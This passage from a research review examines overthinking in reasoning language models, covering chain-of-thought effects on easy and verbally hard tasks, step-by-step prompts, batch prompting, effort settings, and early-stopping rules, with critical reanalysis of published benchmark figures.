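| ASDiv, grade 2 | 92.9% → 95.9% | 54 → 349 |
| ASDiv, grade 3 | 89.0% → 96.8% | 60 → 430 |
| ASDiv, grade 4 | 83.4% → 93.4% | 75 → 553 |
| ASDiv, grade 5 | 76.0% → 90.4% | 127 → 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% → 91.5% | 118 → 1,022 |

The model gained 14 points on grade 5 problems and nearly 17 on GSM8K. These gains may be inflated, because its GSM8K score without thinking, 74.8%, is suspiciously low for a large 2025 model and well below what GPT-4 had scored two years earlier. The model may have answered too briefly in that condition, or the scoring may have missed some right answers.

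The grade 1 results are easier to interpret. With thinking on, the model got every question right, so thinking didn't turn any right answers into wrong ones. With thinking off, the model got 2.6% of the questions wrong. Thinking corrected those answers but took about seven times as many words.

To find out where the extra words go, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro divide chains of thought into "sub-thoughts", each containing an answer. It also labelled how each one related to those before it, for example as a check, a correction or a return to an earlier path. Among chains that proposed at least three different answers, two patterns were common:

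- In the "Explorer" pattern, the model keeps trying alternatives, and the right answer can turn up at any point. The largest Qwen3 model reasoned this way and sometimes abandoned a right answer.
- In the "Late Landing" pattern, the model moves steadily towards its final answer, which is the one most likely to be right, and then checks it repeatedly. Most of the other models did this.

Exploring too long lowered accuracy more than checking too long. On questions about dates hundreds or thousands of days apart, the largest Qwen3 model was right 63.3% of the time when Zhang and colleagues cut its reasoning after eight sub-thoughts, but only 52.9% of the time when it finished normally. Qwen3-32B, which follows the Late Landing pattern, dropped only from 84.8% to 83.8%. Zhang and colleagues picked the eighth sub-thought after seeing the results, which makes the shorter chains look somewhat better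 than they are. These questions are hard for the largest model, which got only 32.2% right without thinking, so its 10-point loss is not evidence that long reasoning hurts on easy questions.

### Tasks that are hard to put into words

People sometimes do worse at a task when they have to describe their thinking. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, adapted six such tasks from psychology to see whether chain of thought has the same effect on models.

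| Task | Why verbal thinking hurts people | Example of the effect on a model |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a string of letters fits a hidden grammar, given 15 examples | They sense the pattern but can't state it | GPT-4o: 87.5% → 64.4% |
| Match a face to one of five pictures | Words lose fine visual detail | GPT-4o: 64.0% → 51.2% |
| Learn the labels of ten vehicles when the obvious rule has exceptions | Explaining favours simple rules | GPT-4o: 2.9 → 12.5 passes through the list |
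| Notice that two statements contradict each other | Explaining how both could be true hides the conflict | GPT-4o: 53.2% → 93.9% |
| Judge how full a cup must be for its water to reach the rim at a given tilt | Imagining the movement works better | GPT-4o: 38% → 40% (not significant) |
| Choose the best of four apartments from a long list of features | There is too much to remember | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 81% → 95% |

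Liu and colleagues predicted harm on the first three tasks because the difficulty there comes from language or from a preference for simple rules, which models probably share. On the last three, people fail because of conditions that models don't share, such as a limited working memory. The results broadly match the prediction. On the grammar task, seven of the eight models tested with both prompts did worse with chain of thought, by 1.8 to 23.1 points. The results on the last three tasks were less uniform than the table suggests, since Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 5 points on one set of contradictions. In the published version, Liu and colleagues call the effects on those tasks mixed.

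The vehicle task shows how reasoning can lead a model away from an answer already in its prompt. Each vehicle had a unique colour, and the prompt still contained the correct labels from earlier passes. When GPT-4o answered directly, it usually had all ten labels right by the second or third pass. When it reasoned first, it relied on a feature that predicted the label 80% of the time, and its score stayed at about eight out of ten.

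In the best-known result, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 57.7% on 440 of the grammar problems, 36.3 points below GPT-4o, which scored 94.0% when it answered directly. Guessing would score 50%. But the two models were also trained differently, and nobody knows what o1-preview would have scored with its reasoning switched off, so it might have done worse than GPT-4o anyway.

GPT-4o's own 23.1-point drop with chain of thought is smaller, but it is stronger evidence because only the prompt changed and the test used all 4,400 problems. On what seem to be the same 440 problems o1-preview was given, GPT-4o with chain of thought scored 62.5%, not far above o1-preview. Reasoning therefore probably caused most of the 36.3-point gap between the two models, though this doesn't prove it. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) also found GPT-4o more accurate than a reasoning model, o3-mini,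 at learning artificial grammars, but it too compares different models.

These results don't show that models overthink easy questions. The grammar task needs little written reasoning, but most of the models got only 54% to 71% of it right even when they answered directly. A shorter chain of thought might not help if the trouble starts as soon as the model tries to state a rule. The face task is closer to a test of easy questions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got 97.8% right when it answered directly and 94.8% when it reasoned first, or 15 more errors in 500 problems.

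Losses this large are also unusual. Liu and colleagues compared their 50 results with 378 earlier comparisons of direct prompting and chain of thought, and found that harm was significantly more common and more severe in their own set. This supports their method of finding such tasks, but it also means their results don't show how often reasoning hurts in general.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

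Purpose-built tests isolate needless reasoning better than the older arithmetic benchmarks do. GSM8K-Zero, for example, is designed so that nearly any calculation is unnecessary. But the questions in such tests can be very unlike the ones people ask. Someone who has just written that a large pizza has 16 slices has no reason to ask how many slices it has, so a model may reasonably interpret the question as meaning something else.

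Trick questions make this problem worse. *DNR Bench* (Bamgbose, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 prompts that a model should answer briefly or decline to answer. In one, a recipe uses 200 mL of milk, with 60% in the batter and the rest split equally between frosting and glaze, but the frosting takes 70 mL instead of the 40 mL an equal split would give it. A DeepSeek model identified the inconsistency early but still wrote more than 29,000 tokens.

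With a limit of 1,000 tokens and no further instructions, GPT-4o got 89 of the 150 prompts right and DeepSeek-R1 got one. But a reply counted as wrong if the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit, and the comparison is again between two different models. When Bamgbose and colleagues explained what kind of answer they wanted and removed the limit, DeepSeek-R1 did better than GPT-4o on average. The original gap reflects long replies and unclear expectations more than an inability to find the right answer.

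The effect of extended thinking also depends on the type of trick in the question. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, it helped with questions about what a speaker really meant. But it hurt on some questions about everyday physics or with misleading wording, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, selected questions in the opposite way to Aggarwal and colleagues. They wanted tasks that are simple for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture, and kept only those that at least one leading model had failed. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, and the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the full set correctly on a single try. Extra reasoning helped much more on text and symbols than on visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

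Current models can still benefit from more reasoning on questions that people find easy. The selection of questions favours this result, because the test used ones that models sometimes fail, which leaves room for improvement. Aggarwal and colleagues instead kept general questions that a model had answered correctly every time, so thinking could correct almost nothing. People ask both kinds of questions every day, but neither test measures the proportion of each.

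## Step-by-step prompts for models already trained to reason

In 2022, models often guessed unless they were told to think step by step. A reasoning model writes out its steps anyway, so the instruction adds much less. In the best-controlled trials, it raises or lowers accuracy by about three points, and the model takes longer to answer. The large gains in one study seem to come mostly from its comparison prompt, which kept the models from reasoning properly.

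### The Wharton trials

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested the instruction "Think step by step" on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. Each model answered every question 25 times with that instruction and 25 times with an instruction to answer directly, without any explanation or thinking.

The table gives the change from direct answers to step-by-step answers, in percentage points.

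| Model | Average accuracy | Questions right in all 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +13.5 | significant fall |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| GPT-4o | between +4.4 and +11.7 | no significant change |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | +4.4 (not significant) | significant fall |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | +2.9 | no notable change |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | +3.1 | no notable change |
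| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) | −3.3 | −13.1 |

Average scores mostly rose for the five models without built-in reasoning, but for three of them, the number of questions they answered correctly on every attempt fell. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its perfect score on 34 questions. The three reasoning models' average scores changed much less, and their replies took 20% to 80% longer, adding 10 to 20 seconds.

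Even the gains of about 3 points for o3-mini and o4-mini may overstate how much the step-by-step instruction helps. The comparison prompt told the models not to think, so part of the gain could come from removing that sentence. When Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction at all, many models reasoned briefly anyway.

### Higher averages and less consistency

Suppose a test has five questions that a model always gets right when it answers directly, and five that it gets right 20% of the time. Reasoning step by step raises its accuracy to 60% on the hard questions but lowers it to 97% on the easy ones.

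| Prompt | Five easy questions | Five hard questions | Average | Right in all 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 100% | 20% | 60% | 5 questions |
| Step by step | 97% | 60% | 78.5% | 2.3 questions |

The average rises by 18.5 points while the number of perfect scores falls by more than half, because a model with a 97% chance of answering a question correctly gets it right 25 times in a row only 47% of the time. If 23 right answers out of 25 were enough, the model would still pass on about 4.8 of the five easy questions, so the large loss comes from applying the strictest threshold to a small harm rate.

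The two measures can differ widely, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It had 26 fewer perfect scores with the step-by-step prompt. If it had missed each of those questions just once in 25 runs, its average would have fallen by only 0.5 points. Its average fell by 3.3 points, and 14 fewer questions reached the 90% threshold, so it must have given more than one extra wrong answer on some questions.

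Meincke and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompts can cause errors on easy questions. That is probably part of the explanation, but a model can also get a perfect score on a multiple-choice question without knowing the answer. If it picks the same one of four options on every run, it will be right 25 times out of 25 on about a quarter of such questions. If reasoning makes it pick different options on different runs, those perfect scores disappear even though its average accuracy stays at 25%.

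### Reasoning models that gained from the prompts

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*. They tested smaller open models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of R1, and found that step-by-step prompts raised accuracy in 72% of cases. The table shows percentage accuracy with three prompts: the bare question, the question with "Let's think step by step", and the question after five worked examples.

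| Model size | ASDiv | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 11.7 / 43.8 / 50.9 | 5.7 / 32.8 / 31.3 | 14.4 / 37.7 / 55.4 |
| 7 billion | 60.2 / 70.8 / 88.8 | 35.7 / 69.6 / 81.1 | 29.4 / 65.8 / 67.2 |
| 8 billion | 84.9 / 85.1 / 81.7 | 78.2 / 79.4 / 69.1 | 64.3 / 68.4 / 66.7 |
| 14 billion | 76.3 / 82.3 / 93.7 | 82.9 / 82.2 / 89.8 | 35.3 / 61.5 / 72.1 |
| 32 billion | 85.7 / 90.1 / 92.5 | 82.7 / 92.0 / 83.2 | 42.3 / 75.6 / 79.0 |

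They conclude that large models gain little on simple sets and a lot on complex ones, and that small models show the reverse. The first half fits the 32-billion-parameter model, which gained 4 to 7 percentage points on ASDiv and 33 to 37 on MATH. The second half depends on measuring gains relative to starting accuracy. With worked examples, the smallest model's accuracy rose by 449% on GSM8K and 285% on MATH, but the GSM8K increase is larger only because the model started so low there. In percentage points, it gained more on MATH (41) than on GSM8K (26).

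The prompts also made the reasoning more consistent in length. On MATH, the bare question often produced fewer than 30 tokens of thinking, but sometimes produced a great many. With worked examples, the correct replies clustered around 100 tokens, about the length of the examples. The instruction alone had an intermediate effect. Ge and colleagues also counted "reflections", such as a sentence beginning "Wait". On MATH, the instruction cut these from 23.5 to 13.9 per problem for the smallest model and from 6.9 to 3.0 for the largest.

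On the 30 problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the largest model averaged 414 reflections per problem when given only the question, probably because its replies got stuck in a loop. Adding the instruction cut the average to 7.8 without lowering accuracy, so nearly all the reflections had been redundant. Accuracy rose only from 10.0% to 13.3%, or from 3 right answers to 4.

### Why the two studies disagree

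Ge and colleagues report starting scores that are far too low for these models. *Learning When to Think* ran the 1.5-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter models on MATH problems with their standard prompt, which contains no worked examples and opens the reply with the marker that the models learned in training to put before their reasoning.

| Prompt on MATH | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
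| Bare question (Ge and colleagues) | 14.4% | 29.4% |
| Best step-by-step prompt (Ge and colleagues) | 55.4% | 67.2% |
| Standard prompt (*Learning When to Think*) | 83.1% | 92.3% |
| Prompt that skips the thinking stage (*Learning When to Think*) | 70.4% | 78.2% |

With the standard prompt, the models averaged 5,622 and 3,928 tokens. Even when *Learning When to Think* made them skip the thinking stage, they scored higher than with any prompt in the other study. The two studies may have used different selections of MATH problems, but that could hardly explain a gap of more than 60 points.

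Ge and colleagues gave most of the models a plain text that began with "Question:" and ended with "Answer:", which encourages short replies. Their step-by-step prompts probably restored some of the reasoning that this format had suppressed. They also limited replies to 2,048 tokens on ASDiv and GSM8K, so a long chain of thought could run out of space before reaching an answer. A prompt that shortened the reasoning would then raise accuracy just by letting the model finish.

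The 8-billion model is an exception. It derives from Llama rather than Qwen, so its prompt began "User:" and ended "Assistant:", which looks more like the start of a chat. With the bare question, it scored 64.3% on MATH, against 35.3% for the 14-billion model. "Let's think step by step" added only 0.2 points on ASDiv, 1.2 on GSM8K and 4.1 on MATH, while worked examples lowered accuracy on the two easier sets. On AIME 2024, the instruction reduced its right answers from 11 to 1. The model differs from the others in more than its prompt, but these results are what we would expect if the other models' large gains came from a poor baseline.

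Meincke and colleagues also used different tasks and models. They put science questions to commercial models that reason regardless of the question's format, so their trials are the better guide to what happens when someone adds a step-by-step instruction to an ordinary request.

In November 2026, Ariel and colleagues tested 36 models to measure how much the gain from a step-by-step prompt depends on the kind of direct answer used as the baseline. For a "requested" answer, they asked the model to give only its final answer. For a "forced" answer, they wrote the opening of the reply themselves and, on most of the tests, stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left it no room to reason. The most accurate model, Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off, scored 2.7 points higher on MATH-500 with a step-by-step prompt than with requested answers, and 16.0 points higher than with forced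 ones.

The difference arose because Qwen4-Max wrote more than 16 tokens on 79% of the questions that asked for only the answer. Even when Ariel and colleagues told 29 open models not to show working under any circumstances, the models still replied at length a third of the time. The team also examined 20 published comparisons, 16 of which had done nothing to prevent such replies. A small gain from a step-by-step prompt can therefore mean either that reasoning doesn't help or that the model was already reasoning without the prompt.

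### Several questions in one prompt

Some prompts shorten a reasoning model's thinking without asking it to think less. In *Reasoning Under Constraint*, Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025) tested batch prompting by putting up to 15 questions from the same benchmark into one prompt. They used 13 benchmarks with 100 questions each. DeepSeek-R1's average reasoning length fell 77%, from 2,973 tokens per question to 689, and its average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 79.4%.

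The gains varied widely between tests. More than a third of the average gain came from SciTab, a set of scientific claims to check against tables, where accuracy rose from 71% to 97%. OpenAI's o1 gained only one point on the same set. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 went from 98 right answers to 96, while its reasoning shortened from 1,778 tokens to 432.

GSM8K is one of five tests on which both models scored at least 95% without batching. Across these five, batching cut DeepSeek-R1's reasoning by 84%, and its right answers went from 487 to 486 out of 500. Most of its reasoning on these questions was therefore redundant, and removing it neither prevented nor caused many errors.

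Where batching did raise accuracy, shorter reasoning was only one possible cause. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to join the last letters of five names. It found the right answer within a few hundred tokens, then went on for more than 5,000, considering accents and capital letters, until the connection timed out. Srivastava and colleagues counted this as an error, although the model never chose a wrong answer. In another case, it found the right letters but put a space between them, and it used the correct format when the prompt included similar questions. The other questions in a batch can thus show the model what form of answer is expected.

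The token counts also need confirmation from another study. The averages for DeepSeek-R1 and o1 before batching have the same two digits after the decimal point in 14 of 16 columns, such as 1,777.57 and 1,792.57 on GSM8K. Separate measurements of two models would almost never match this often, so the o1 results are weak support for the DeepSeek-R1 results.

Asking models to reason less worked poorly. Srivastava and colleagues told models to use no more than 100 tokens for thinking on the Game of 24, which involves making 24 from four numbers. DeepSeek-R1 still used 1,256 tokens, and its accuracy fell from 97% to 85%. OpenAI's o1 cut its reasoning by only 17%, but its accuracy fell from 96% to 45%.

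### Matching effort to difficulty

An ideal prompt would shorten the reasoning about the bottle caps and leave the reasoning about the house alone. *Learning When to Think* tried to do this by placing an ellipsis after the marker that opens the model's thinking, so the model could continue or stop at once. But how often it stopped did not depend on the difficulty of the problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH also fell from 83.1% to 78.2%, and its average output length fell by a quarter. Other wordings did no better at matching effort to difficulty.

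Reinforcement learning with the same ellipsis in place worked better. The model received a larger reward for a right answer without thinking than for a right answer with thinking, and a penalty for a wrong answer without thinking. After three stages of training, it skipped thinking mostly on easier problems. It scored 84.0% on MATH with 2,195 tokens, less than half the original length.

The trained model was right 90.1% of the time when it skipped its thinking and 56.4% when it did not. Those figures imply it skipped thinking on about four-fifths of the problems. But the replies without thinking averaged 1,592 tokens, and *Learning When to Think* acknowledges that the model sometimes moved its reasoning into the answer.

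When models can either write out their working or skip it, they adjust a little to difficulty even without such training. Ariel and colleagues scored each question's difficulty by how many of the other models got it wrong. On both mathematics sets, each 10-point increase in difficulty raised the odds of a long reply by 11%, even though the models had been told to give only the answer.

### Effort settings

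Developers now give users a more direct control, an effort setting sent with the request but separate from the prompt, which tells the model how much to reason. OpenAI offers up to seven levels, from "none" to "max", depending on the model, and its GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none".

Experiments in 2026 mostly show large gains from the first increase in reasoning effort and smaller gains from later ones. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) gave models pictures of mazes. GPT-5.4 solved 12 with no reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) used logic problems of increasing length about what is in front of or behind what.

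| GPT-5.4's effort | Shorter problems: accuracy | Tokens | Longest problems: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.7% | 1,014 | 64.5% | 3,623 |
| Medium | 99.4% | 1,641 | 85.0% | 10,230 |
| High | 99.9% | 2,052 | 94.0% | 15,130 |

On the shorter problems, high effort used twice as many tokens as low effort for a gain of 2.2 points. Most of that reasoning was redundant, but it didn't lower accuracy, which agrees with the results on easy questions in OptimalThinkingBench.

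More effort sometimes lowers accuracy, though the clearest recent case involves hard questions. In *CaveBench* (2026), models had to work out physical events from images in six steps. Raising effort from low to high increased the accuracy of a model called Sol from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0% (from 31 to 16 right answers out of 200). *CaveBench* suggests that extra reasoning may draw in more image details that the model has misread. On the open-ended scientific tasks of *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5's estimates scored 2.9 times better at high effort than at its default.

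Prompts that ask for more deliberation can also hurt when a question has no definite answer. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) compared a direct prompt with four that asked for increasing amounts of reasoning. Models identified undetermined questions 77.1% of the time with the direct prompt and 62.1% with the longest, perhaps because continued reasoning may lead a model to settle on an unsupported answer. On questions that did have an answer, accuracy stayed within two points of the original 83.7%.

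A higher effort setting doesn't guarantee that the model will reason. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to choose between fixed options 720 times at each level. The model reasoned before answering in none of the replies at low and medium effort, in 24 at high effort and in about a fifth at the maximum.

### What developers advise

OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* advises against chain-of-thought prompts for its o-series models because they are unnecessary and "can sometimes hinder" performance. OpenAI now files that guide under its legacy products, but it gives similar advice for the later GPT-5.5, recommending that users describe the desired result and leave out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. For example, a prompt to show each deduction on a tax form specifies the result, while a prompt to split every problem into five sub-questions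 specifies a method that the problem may not need.

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* recommends choosing an effort level first and adding instructions to the prompt only if the model still thinks too much or too little. It suggests "Please think hard before responding" for difficult messages and "Answer directly without deliberating" for routine ones. But in Anthropic's tests, the second prompt did not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above. Explicit token limits also worked poorly on older models.

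Both companies say their models adjust their reasoning to the difficulty of each request, with some exceptions. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply at high effort or above, so a user who chooses such a setting for the bottle cap problem can expect some redundant reasoning. Neither company's guidance includes accuracy figures for easy and hard questions, and Anthropic advises users to compare accuracy, length and delay on a sample of their own requests.

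Some of the newest advice is about when to stop. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thinks for too long, and Anthropic suggests telling it to commit to one approach and reconsider only if new information contradicts its reasoning. For programming, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* similarly says that once the required tests pass, the model should repeat or extend them only after a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern.

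## Rules for stopping

A stopping rule determines, during a model's reasoning, whether the model answers now or continues. On easy questions, the better rules remove up to about half of the reasoning with little effect on accuracy. Stopping early rarely prevents a mistake on these questions, because models seldom abandon a right answer to an easy question. On hard questions, some rules stop the reasoning much too soon.

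### Cutting the reasoning at every point

Caldarella and colleagues cut finished chains of thought at many points and forced the model to answer at each one. Oracle stopping then uses the answer key to pick the best cut, which gives an estimate of how much perfect stopping would help.

Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, cut the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, after every sentence.

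| Test | Normal accuracy | With oracle stopping | Normal thinking tokens | Tokens saved by oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.1% | 97.8% | 1,578 | 69% |
| MATH-500 | 95.3% | 99.8% | 6,360 | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.1% | 86.7% | 19,294 | 42% |
| AIME 2025 | 76.2% | 93.3% | 21,317 | 46% |

On GSM8K, the model could have stopped after about 490 tokens on average, so more than two-thirds of its reasoning was redundant. But perfect stopping would have raised accuracy by only 2.7 points. A real rule that corrected all the same answers but made 1% of the right ones wrong would lose about a third of that gain.

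In one clear case of harmful overthinking, the model had to count the different values 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 can take when brackets are added. It found all four (144, 126, 122 and 121), but then went on to check all 14 ways of placing the brackets and answered 14 instead of 4.

Caldarella and colleagues found much larger gains on hard text questions. Oracle stopping raised a Qwen3 model's score on GPQA by 22 points, to 77.9%, and its score on AIME 2025 from 58.3% to 91.7%. On AIME, the right answer first appeared after about 30 reasoning steps on average, while the complete chains had 373. However, the AIME scores would match 7 and 11 right answers out of 12, so the test may have included only 12 problems.

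Most of their experiments used questions with images, and many of those questions needed no written reasoning. AI2D is a set of diagram questions, and the models got about 80% to 84% of them right. On 4% to 8% of the questions, the models reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one. On MathVision, a harder set, one model did so on 23%. The added errors were mostly misread images or faulty logic, and seldom arithmetic. One model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared, then changed its answer to herring, although its own explanation had the herring increasing.

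Shorter reasoning did not solve the problem. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped the models after five identical forced answers in a row, the reasoning became 48% shorter, but average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. They also report that harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% of questions to 18.4%, but the figures are inconsistent. By their definitions, accuracy plus the share of harmful cases equals oracle accuracy. Cutting a chain short can't raise this sum, yet it rises from 76.6% to 82.7%. The fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence than the reported rise in harm.

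### Why oracle stopping overstates the gain

Oracle stopping counts a question as solved if any cut gives the right answer, even by luck. Suppose a model knows nothing about a question with four options and guesses afresh at each of ten cuts. Its final answer is right 25% of the time, but at least one of the ten guesses is right 94% of the time. Real forced answers vary less than these guesses because they share much of the same preceding text, but luck can still raise the oracle's score.

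Liu and Wang (2025) describe what they regard as an example of overthinking in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*. Asked who voices Nala in *The Lion King*, a model considered Jennifer Hudson, then Moira Kelly, then Eliza Dushku, and ended with Julie Kavner. The expected answer is Moira Kelly, so stopping the model when it mentioned her would have counted the question as solved, even though the name was only a guess that the model rejected at once.

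Asking for several answers at each cut reduces the role of luck. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, did this for six models. They generated 16 chains of thought per question, cut each one about every 256 tokens, and drew 16 answers at every cut. Let L(k) be the number of thinking tokens kept at cut k, P(k) the share of the 16 answers that are right, and n the end of the chain. If k* is the earliest cut with the highest P, then

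overthinking ratio = 1 − L(k*)/L(n)

accuracy degradation = P(k*) − P(n)

For example, if a chain has 1,000 tokens, and 12 of 16 answers are right after 300 tokens but only 11 at the end, the overthinking ratio is 70% and the degradation is 6.25 percentage points. The table gives the ratio in percent, followed by the degradation in points. The last column also includes AIME and a set of programming problems.

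| Model | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 45.4 / 1.7 | 35.4 / 16.2 | 41.1 / 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 89.3 / 1.2 | 71.6 / 14.2 | 70.5 / 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.0 / 1.7 | 73.9 / 10.7 | 74.4 / 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 82.4 / 2.8 | 58.8 / 25.6 | 66.7 / 13.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 79.3 / 1.8 | 65.2 / 18.7 | 64.8 / 9.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 84.6 / 1.8 | 63.6 / 16.4 | 68.6 / 8.9 |

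These models' reasoning was most redundant on MATH-500, where they got about 95% of the problems right, but their accuracy also fell least there. Long reasoning past the best stopping point is therefore a poor sign that accuracy has suffered.

The losses on GPQA are probably overestimated, because luck still affects which cut looks best. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right at each of 20 cuts, so continuing does no harm. With 16 answers per cut, the best cut will look about 73% accurate on average, and the model will appear to lose 23 points by continuing. This can't happen on a question that the model always gets right.

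Guan and colleagues tested the effect by using fewer answers per cut. The average loss was 11.1 points with 4 answers and 9.0 with all 16. The loss was still falling at 16, so more answers would probably lower it further.

The overthinking ratio has a different weakness, because it counts the whole chain as overthinking when every forced answer is wrong. P is then zero at every cut, so the earliest "best" cut comes before any reasoning. This has little effect on MATH-500 but could raise the ratio considerably on AIME, where the models failed about a third of the time.

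### Stopping when answers agree

An obvious sign that a model has reasoned enough is that its answer has stopped changing. Progressive-Hint Prompting stops when two successive answers match. *BloomWise* (Zoumpoulidi, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2024) uses the same test with more varied prompts, based on the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a ranking of thinking skills used in education. The model tries to solve the problem first by remembering, then by understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. If no two consecutive prompts give the same number, the program returns the last answer.

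One problem asks how long ago Raymond's son was born, given that Raymond was 23 at the time and was born 6 years before Samantha, who is now 31. On the first prompt, the model subtracted 6 from 31 and got 25 for Raymond's age instead of 37. The second and third prompts gave matching answers, so the program stopped. The bottle cap problem would normally take two prompts.

The table gives average accuracy in percent for four models.

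| Test | Chain of thought | BloomWise, early stop | Vote among all six prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 91.2 | 94.3 | 94.6 |
| GSM8K | 90.6 | 93.2 | 94.2 |
| GSM-hard (GSM8K with large numbers) | 46.7 | 50.1 | 51.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5 | 15.8 | 15.8 |

All four models improved on SVAMP, where most problems are short, so the extra prompts did no overall harm there. But most of the average gain on GSM8K came from the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the gain on AIME was one problem per model.

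The improvement seems to come much more from comparing answers than from the thinking skills. Across all 3,890 problems, Llama 3.1 8B got 59% to 64% right with any one of the six prompts, about 62% with an ordinary chain of thought, and about 70% with the stopping rule. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues don't compare BloomWise with a vote among the same number of ordinary answers, so the special prompts may be unnecessary.

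Liu and Wang apply the agreement test within a single chain of thought. After each sentence, their program makes the model give an answer, and it ends the reasoning once ten answers in a row are the same. The invented example below uses three in a row to keep it short. In the example, the answer of $195,000 comes from applying the 150% to the price and the repairs together.

| Sentence | Bottle caps | Forced answer | House | Forced answer |
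|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The box holds 7 caps. | 14 | Josh paid $80,000. | $195,000 |
| 2 | Linda adds 7 more. | 14 | He spent $50,000 on repairs. | $195,000 |
| 3 | 7 + 7 = 14. | 14 (stop) | He spent $130,000 in total. | $195,000 (stop) |
| 4 | Check: 14 − 7 = 7. | | The 150% applies to the price, so the rise is $120,000. | $70,000 |
| 5 | The answer is 14. | | The house is worth $200,000. | $70,000 |
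| 6 | | | The profit is $70,000. | $70,000 |

The rule saves two unnecessary sentences on the bottle caps problem. On the house problem, the first three sentences only gather the costs, so the model's first guess doesn't change and is wrongly treated as settled. Requiring four matching answers would prevent this error but would add a sentence to the model's reasoning about the bottle caps.

The results show the same weakness. The table gives accuracy in percent for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, with the change in tokens in brackets. Learn-to-Stop, another rule from the same paper, trains a small neural network to predict from the model's internal activity whether the current answer will be the final one. The last column gives results for a prompt that asks the model to limit its thinking to 100 words. NaturalQuestions consists of factual questions.

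| Test | Full reasoning | Ten matching answers | Learn-to-Stop | 100-word request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 35.0 | 38.4 (−37%) | 38.0 (−48%) | 37.2 (−42%) |
| GSM8K | 89.4 | 87.6 (−18%) | 86.8 (−33%) | 93.4 (+1%) |
| MATH-500 | 91.0 | 55.0 (−75%) | 90.0 (−17%) | 88.0 (−34%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.3 | 14.1 (−77%) | 30.3 (−18%) | 27.3 (−41%) |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 13.3 (−82%) | not tested | 60.0 (−43%) |

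Waiting for ten matching answers worked well only on NaturalQuestions, where it raised the accuracy of all five models tested by 0.8 to 4.0 points. These questions need little reasoning, but the models got only 12% to 50% of them right. On GSM8K, four of the five models lost 1.8 to 9.4 points of accuracy. On AIME 2024, the model in the table fell from 22 right answers to 4.

Learn-to-Stop avoided the collapse on MATH-500 and GPQA, but it needed different thresholds for different tests. Liu and Wang used sample questions from each test to set the required confidence, which was 99% on GSM8K and MATH-500 but only 50% on NaturalQuestions and GPQA. A user with a mixed set of questions would have to choose a threshold without knowing which kind comes next. The network also learns to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong, so its training doesn't teach it to prevent wrong answers.

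Liu and Wang also measured how far into its reasoning the model settled on its final answer. This point was most often near the start on NaturalQuestions, about 80% of the way through on GSM8K and MATH-500, and about 90% on GPQA and AIME. The oracle in *ThinkBrake* used only 31% of the tokens on GSM8K, but the two results come from different models and different measures. The oracle stops at the first right answer, even if the model then changes its answer several times before returning to it. A real stopping rule can't distinguish a right answer that the model will change from one it will keep.

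### Stopping when the model is close to stopping

ThinkBrake looks at how likely the model is to end its thinking. A reasoning model does this by writing a special end marker, which competes with every other possible next token. At the end of each sentence, the rule of Song and colleagues compares the probability of the marker with that of the most likely other token, and stops the reasoning if

log(p(best other token) / p(end marker)) ≤ τ

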